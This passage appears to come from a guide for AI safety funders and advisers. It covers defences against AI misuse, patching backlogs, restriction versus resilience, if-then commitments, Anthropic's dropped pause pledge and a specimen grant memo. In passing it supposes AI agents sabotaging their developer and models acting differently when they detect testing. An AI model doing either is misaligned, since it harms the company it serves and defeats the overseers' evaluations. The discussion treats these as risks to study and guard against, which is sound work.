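Methods against loss of control lose less of their value when dangerous capabilities spread. Training models on the reasons for good behaviour makes one company's agents less likely to sabotage that company, whatever other developers do, though it can't protect anyone from a careless developer's model. Tests for dangerous capabilities become more valuable, because defenders can use the results to prepare for what is coming. Defences outside the model, such as fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic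 DNA, work against every copy of a model, including stolen ones.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument on the fact that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time. A government can regulate the frontier, meaning the strongest current models, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. A frontier rule can stay narrow because few companies can afford to train the strongest models, but a rule about a fixed capability has to cover more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

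Toner therefore recommends concentrating on the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. She supports lengthening it by having developers delay wide release and researchers forecast dangerous capabilities sooner. She opposes the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to stop the spread indefinitely, because that would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

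Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse because societies have long experience adapting to people misusing dangerous tools, but no experience living with machines more capable than humans.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to look for defences by tracing the steps from a new capability to serious damage: developers build it, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety methods change what developers build or release. Adaptation means taking the model and its spread as given and trying to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage. In the table, the power grid examples come from their paper, and the pathogen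 examples apply their scheme mostly to measures that Toner lists.

| Aim | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders early and agree to prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Find and fix software flaws | Stockpile masks and other protective equipment |
| Remedy | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid | Prepare to produce treatments and vaccines quickly |

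The effects multiply, since

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

If each of the three kinds of measure cuts its own term by 30%, the expected damage falls to 0.7^3, or about 34%, of its original level. Attackers will respond by looking for weaker targets, so the real reduction would probably be smaller. But these measures help even if not everyone adopts them, since a hospital with backup power is safer even when the next one has none.

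### When a defence is six months late

Suppose a defence takes four months to build and six to install. Work starts when a leading company releases a model with the dangerous capability, and open-weight models gain the same capability four months later.

months late = time to build + time to install − lag − head start

which is 4 + 6 − 4 − 0, or six months. The lag may be longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, put it at four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, at six to seven. With a seven-month lag, the same defence would be three months late.

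| Remedy | Months gained | Months late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| Start six months early, on a forecast | 6 | 0 |
| Give defenders the model three months before its release | 3 | 3 |
| Persuade open-weight developers to wait two months | 2 | 4 |
| Install in three months instead of six | 3 | 3 |

Starting work on the basis of a forecast closes the whole gap but wastes money if the forecast is wrong. If the head start costs $20 million and removing six months of exposure is worth $100 million, starting early is worthwhile only if the forecast has more than a 20% chance of being right. A forecast also doesn't help with work that requires the model itself. For example, a hospital can buy generators in advance, but its suppliers can't fix a flaw until someone has found it.

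Early access for defenders solves that problem, but one of them might leak or misuse the model. Delaying open release works only if every developer close to the capability agrees, which is also the weakness of the biology team's filter. The benefit of faster installation lasts longest, because an organisation that has learned to install fixes in three months can do it again when the next capability arrives. In this example, faster installation and early access together would close the gap without a forecast or a delay.

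Protection also arrives gradually, which the six-month figure doesn't reflect. In this example, installation begins just as attackers get the capability, so if it proceeds evenly, half the systems on average are unprotected during the six months. Defenders can reduce the harm further by starting with hospitals and power companies, where an attack would do the most damage.

Tests of closed models can give some warning before dangerous capabilities spread. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone may be able to download a model this capable by about the middle of 2027. A defence that takes ten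 months to develop would not be ready until October 2027, even if work began in December 2026.

### Software security in 2026

Software companies have tried this strategy on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Next Web reports that OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic widened access in October by merging its programmes for defenders into three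 tiers.

The first defenders had a head start of at most about seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model available since November matched a Claude model from June on three simulated networks.

Seven months should have been enough to patch any single flaw and install the patch. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Users then have to install the patch, which takes a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to February data reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The two steps together take a little over three months.

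Defenders had too few people to deal with thousands of flaws at once. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for open-source software showed 37,966 possible flaws. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after such software, had received reports of 5,087 and fixed 629, which is 12% of the reported flaws and under 2% of the possible ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

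Critics think even this record makes the programme look better than it is. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that outsiders had to take the company's word for its results. Anthropic now publishes the details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends.

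The two counts of fixes conflict, but both are low, partly because many reports are recent and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster, using another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Funding maintainers would therefore probably prevent more harm than funding the search for more flaws.

Installing patches slowly is dangerous because attackers are quick. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average. A patch can even help attackers, who now use language models to work backwards from it to the flaw it repairs.

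But rushing can also do damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a week of failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patching. Some systems patched after an alert about flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, had not come back up as expected.

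The evidence about the other outages is weaker. The government and several of the companies said nothing linked the outages to each other or to a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix but did not say what the fix was for. Security specialists in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) call hurried patching a likely major factor. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and organisations often install emergency patches within hours, before they finish testing them. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching could cause more outages but still called the pace "vital" (Starks, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, 2026).

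Whether an organisation should test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose testing takes ten days, an attack would cost $50 million, and each day without the patch carries a 0.1% chance of one. The expected cost of waiting is then 10 × 0.001 × $50 million, or $500,000. If an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million outage, the expected cost of installing it immediately is $100,000, so the organisation shouldn't wait. If the daily chance of attack is instead 0.01%, the expected cost of waiting falls to $50,000 and the organisation should test first.

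Most flaws are probably of the less urgent kind. Of the 100,000 that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363. A funder could pay for better predictions of which flaws attackers will exploit, and for tools that test patches faster or quickly undo bad ones.

### Why biology needs an earlier start

Copying a finished software patch costs almost nothing, but people have to manufacture and deliver every mask and dose of vaccine. Even with enormous funding and a known virus, Operation Warp Speed took months to get its first vaccines authorised, and people still had to receive them. Early access to an AI model would help defenders less against engineered pathogens than in software, because they can't make a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has designed yet.

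Biological defence therefore depends on forecasts and on measures that work against many pathogens. Toner suggests antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert.

She also thought the warning had already come, because developers' tests suggested that models would soon help novices create known pathogens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025, so she may have been early. But acting on a false alarm wastes little if the defence also protects people from natural outbreaks.

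### Restricting access or building resilience

If defence is much harder than attack, the case for restricting access is stronger. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) supports restricting an AI capability when other measures are not enough, the possible harm is great, and there is a targeted way to do it. A blunt restriction can prevent more good uses than bad ones. Removing virology from a model to stop it helping terrorists, for example, also stops it helping medical students. Restrictions can also apply to things other than AI. Controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, limit access to dangerous chemicals and their ingredients more than they limit information about them.

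Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will spread gradually. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, and warn about extraordinary controls, which tend to act on predicted harm, burden people who did not cause it and bypass ordinary lawmaking. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so keeping a capability scarce would require limits on open-weight models and perhaps on paid access to closed ones. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the controls, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

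Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computing. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later became the basis of online banking. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders have benefited from having them freely available. They admit that such transitions were painful. Teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Bernardi and colleagues similarly note that measures to reduce smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood.

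The computing examples are persuasive about harms that people can repair, but much less reassuring about an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone adapted. Still, the two sides disagree less about biology than their labels would lead one to expect, since Kapoor and Narayanan also want to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials. Anderljung also co-wrote Bernardi's paper on adaptation. The two sides differ mainly over restricting the models themselves.

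Restricting a model is most useful when a defence is being built but would not be ready by the model's release, because each month of delay then means one less month of exposure. If the defence is already in place, the delay achieves nothing, and if nobody is building one, the delay only postpones the harm. A government that asks developers to hold back a model should therefore say which defence it is waiting for and when that defence will be ready. This would also make it harder for a temporary restriction to become permanent.

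### Ranking defensive projects

An adviser can compare defensive projects using their lead time, the benefit of having them if safety methods fail, and the benefit if those methods succeed. If s is the chance that safety methods succeed, the expected benefit of each month that a project is in place is

(1 − s) × benefit if they fail + s × benefit if they succeed

The table compares five projects of equal cost, and their benefits are invented. It assumes that the dangerous capability will be widely available in six months for software and 24 months for biology.

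| Project | Lead time (months) | Months to spare | Benefit if methods fail | Benefit if they succeed | Expected benefit, s = 0.3 | Expected benefit, s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-detection network | 36 | −12 | 12 | 8 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 12 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Stockpile of masks | 18 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Faster testing and installation of patches | 9 | −3 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
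| Detector for one model's malicious code | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The detection network and the patching project should start first, because they are already late and each month of waiting adds a month without protection. If the biological danger arrives in 24 months, the mask stockpile could wait six months and DNA screening a year. If it arrives in nine, screening begun today would be three months late, so the adviser should start screening now if there is money left. The malicious-code detector has no time to spare either, but it does too little good to come before the others.

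If safety methods are likely to succeed, DNA screening falls from second place to fourth, because most of its benefit comes when those methods fail. The detection network ranks first either way, since it also detects natural outbreaks. Funders can therefore agree on it even if they disagree about how well safety research will go. The foundation's $5 million could pay for a trial in one city, though not for a national network, and a government could then expand the trial.

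## Writing the advice and saying when it should change

The adviser now has many pages of estimates, but the foundation's board has half an hour to make one decision and badly wants someone to say what will work. If the analysis finds that a method has a 10% chance of being ready in time, the adviser also has to recommend what to do about it, and to write the recommendation so that a reader in a hurry can still see how uncertain the 10% is.

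Advisers are tempted to leave out uncertainty because a confident memo is easier to act on. Manski calls this "incredible certitude", and the term fits safety research as well as it fits economics. False certainty also makes advice hard to correct. A board that expected success may keep funding a failing project to avoid admitting a mistake. If it had expected such projects to fail nine times in ten, it could move the money without having to admit one.

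The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts the issue advocate, who argues for one course of action, with the honest broker, who widens the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, wants advisers to give plural and conditional advice, offering several defensible courses and stating which assumptions or values favour each. A board with half an hour may find this unhelpful, since it wanted the adviser to narrow the options. The adviser can still recommend one option and briefly state the conditions that favour others. For example, the adviser could recommend funding the team that trains models on reasons, but add that the board should instead fund the screening of DNA orders if it cares mainly about misuse, or faster patching if it expects powerful AI before 2028.

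Conditional advice also suits a technology that is still changing. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, discuss a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control while it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. A funder can do this by paying in stages and by backing methods that don't all need the same expensive equipment. But good researchers may not join a project with only six months' money, so no stage should be shorter than the time it takes to learn something.

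### How much evidence to wait for

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, but they deliberately make no policy recommendations, so their readers have to decide how much evidence is enough. Some companies have already had to make that decision. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards, without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

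In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and a multidisciplinary group proposed a plan for evidence-based AI policy. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that a lack of good evidence should not stop governments from acting, because policy can help produce it faster. The plan would encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

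A few months earlier, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had criticised a 2024 article by many of the same people that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and his co-authors reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and nobody has data on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been 0.9^9, or 39%, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

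Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor, testifying to the US Congress about tobacco, opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article did not disclose their industry ties in it. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

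Their own proposal is based on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of the strongest models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and reports of serious incidents.

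The two groups therefore agree on a good deal. They differ mainly over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts something, and one standard can't fit every restriction. If a rule costs C and would prevent harm worth B if the danger is real, it is worth adopting when

chance that the danger is real > C / B

Suppose incident reporting costs $2 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm a year if the danger is real. It is worth having if the chance of that is above 2%. A ban on release that costs $500 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worth it only if the chance is above 50%. An adviser should ask for strong evidence before recommending an expensive or irreversible step, but accept weak evidence for a cheap step that will produce better evidence.

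### Commitments tied to a test result

People who disagree about a danger can still agree in advance on what to do if it appears. An if-then commitment specifies a test result and the measure that must follow it. Painter (2025) gives a typical example in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must make the model refuse such requests reliably and protect its parameters from theft. Until those safeguards are ready, the developer must stop making its models more capable.

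Someone who thinks such a model is decades away loses little by agreeing to the commitment, since it requires nothing until the model exists. Painter, policy director at METR, had also seen companies put more people and money into security and safety once they realised this work could one day delay their next model.

But the test may be inconclusive. Suppose a developer promises new safeguards once AI doubles a novice's chance of completing core laboratory tasks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues neither proved a doubling nor ruled one out. The developer would therefore need the safeguards now if they apply until a doubling is ruled out, but not if they apply only once a trial has proved one. The promise could mean either, so the developer should specify which in the commitment.

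A more serious weakness is that the promised safeguard may not exist when the model fails the test. The developer must then stop or break its promise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguard is missing when the capability arrives, and a 20% chance that the developer would really stop while its competitors carried on. The chance that it goes ahead unprotected is

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

or 40%. The developer can lower this by adding a fallback that it already knows how to carry out, such as using the model only inside the company, for a short list of tasks, with a record of everything it does. If there is a 90% chance that the developer would keep to the fallback, the chance that it goes ahead with no protection at all drops to 5%. The fallback is weaker than the missing safeguard, but the developer is much more likely to use it.

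### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter ones planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

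Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the state of testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protecting a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive also pointed to competition, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

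Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the old rules affected the company. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also found that unreachable goals gave staff little to work towards. An achievable goal, strong protection against jailbreaks for requests about chemical and biological weapons, had worked much better. Anthropic had promised this protection, and he believes it would not have achieved it without something like the policy.

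Many critics object less to the new policy than to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it better to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but concluded that only statements of intent remained. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports Painter's worry about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit justifies one small concession after another.

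Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise was always conditional, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they came to see the roadmap and risk reports as valuable additions. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should press harder for regulation, and Amodei has since done so in his November proposals for pacing the whole industry.

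Anthropic's reasons are good reasons not to have made the promise, but they are a weaker excuse for not keeping it, because part of the problem was visible from the start. Karnofsky, who helped design such policies in 2023, writes that he already thought security against state hackers was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He assumed that companies would eventually work something out. An adviser reviewing a commitment like this should ask at the outset what happens if the safeguard is missing, and have the company put its answer in the main text. They should also note which version of the policy their advice relies on, since Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May.

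### What official advice recommends

A funder can also start from priorities that large groups of experts have agreed on. The 2025 Singapore Consensus divided research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds society's resilience as a fourth, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It also sorts priorities by policy area, which helps a funder see what kind of work is missing. On AI-generated images of child abuse, for example, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and mainly want common standards and wider adoption, so new research may help less there. On loss of control, they still want basic tools, such as tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested.

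In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio instead called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A fixed share is easy to understand, and it puts competing companies under the same rule. But a company could meet it by relabelling ordinary work as safety research, and the rule leaves open which methods to support. The advice is useful to a government setting a budget, but not to a foundation that already spends all its money on safety.

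Defence planners prepare for an attack if it is plausible and serious enough, without first agreeing on its probability. In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should treat forecasts of advanced AI the same way. They recommend plans that are useful in many scenarios and explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

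The second example shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. METR's October assessment estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress, but we can't tell from that what share of the research AI does. A funder should base the trigger on something that somebody already measures, or pay someone to measure it.

### A specimen memo

The following memo advises the foundation on the fourth team, which wants $5 million to train models on the reasons for good behaviour. It uses the earlier estimates and assumes a pilot would cost $500,000.

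> To the board, 7 December 2026
>
> I recommend paying $500,000 for a six-month pilot, reserving $5 million for a full grant, and deciding on the grant in July. A full grant is worth making if the chance that this method will be ready in time is above 8%. That chance is now about 10%, with a range of 5–21%. I recommend waiting because a successful pilot would raise the range to 9–37%, while a failed one would put all of it below 8%. This advice assumes that the deadline falls between late 2027 and late 2030 and that the dangerous systems resemble today's models. The method does little against misuse, so if that is your main concern, I recommend funding the screening of DNA orders instead. The project should expand if an independent audit, in situations unlike the training, finds at least 50% less misbehaviour than after ordinary training. The result must hold at the cautious end of the error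 range, with no loss of general ability. If the pilot misses that mark or the result is unclear, the project should end. The team has one attempt, and receives three months' closing pay if the project ends. The board should review this advice on 5 July 2027 and every six months after that. It should also meet within two weeks if a leading developer reports that AI has completed a research project of several weeks unaided, or if a cheaper method does as well. If the method fails, I recommend spending the $5 million on a one-city trial of disease detection, which is useful whether or not other safety methods succeed.

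Each range allows for its central estimate being wrong by a factor of two. Today's range includes the 8% break-even point, so the evidence does not settle whether to make the full grant. After the pilot, the whole range lies on one side of that point. A board member who disagrees with the 10% estimate can also see how far it would have to move to change the decision.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

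The memo allows only one attempt because repeated attempts would weaken the evidence. In the earlier calculation, a method that would not both work and carry over still had a 30% chance of passing the pilot. If the team could make three independent attempts and report the best, that chance would rise to

1 − 0.7^3 = 0.66

and a pass would leave only a 39% chance that the method works and carries over, compared with 53% after a single attempt. A team that changes its method and wants another try should make a new proposal, so that the board knows about the earlier failure.

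Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is a reason to soften the consequences of failure. If one bad result would put the whole team out of work the next day, they have a strong incentive to choose an easy test or explain the result away. Three months' pay for the team when a project closes costs the foundation little compared with $5 million spent on a method that doesn't work. An outside auditor also helps, provided the auditor's next contract doesn't depend on the team.

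Reviews have to be frequent enough to affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI with very large effects arrives in the late 2020s. If an important change is equally likely to happen at any time, a board that meets yearly learns of it six months late on average. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, so a new capability could be widely available before the board discussed it. Reviewing every six months cuts the average delay to three months, and the board can meet sooner if one of the memo's triggers occurs.

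A trigger also has to be precise enough that people can tell whether it has been met. In April Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. He did not say how long a pause or how large a cost would count, so people can argue about whether Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay meets his condition.

### Common faults and how to spot them

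Readers should be suspicious of a forecast that gives only one date. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Even with the same definition, asking the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of dates guards against this only if part of the plan would be useful at each end of the range.

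| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Single-date forecast | Every project finishes just before the same year | Give the chances of several dates, and test the plan against an early one |
| Assuming the method works | The plan has no budget or task for the case where it fails | Say where the money goes after a failure |
| False precision | A figure such as 12.4% appears without a range or a source | Give a range and the assumption that affects it most |
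| Missing safeguard | The plan relies on a protection that nobody has built | Add a weaker fallback that exists |
| Vague trigger | The plan changes "if risks become serious" | Name the measurement, the number and the person who checks it |
| Only one real option | The alternatives are plainly worse in every way | Add the option that a well-informed critic would choose |
| Shared assumption | One discovery would make every project useless | Replace at least one project with one that doesn't need the assumption |

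A plan that assumes its method works can be hard to recognise because each step may look sensible on its own. The adviser can check for this assumption by crossing out the method and everything that depends on it, then reading what is left. If the training method is crossed out of the foundation's memo, the foundation still has $5 million, a date for deciding what to do with the money, and another project to fund.
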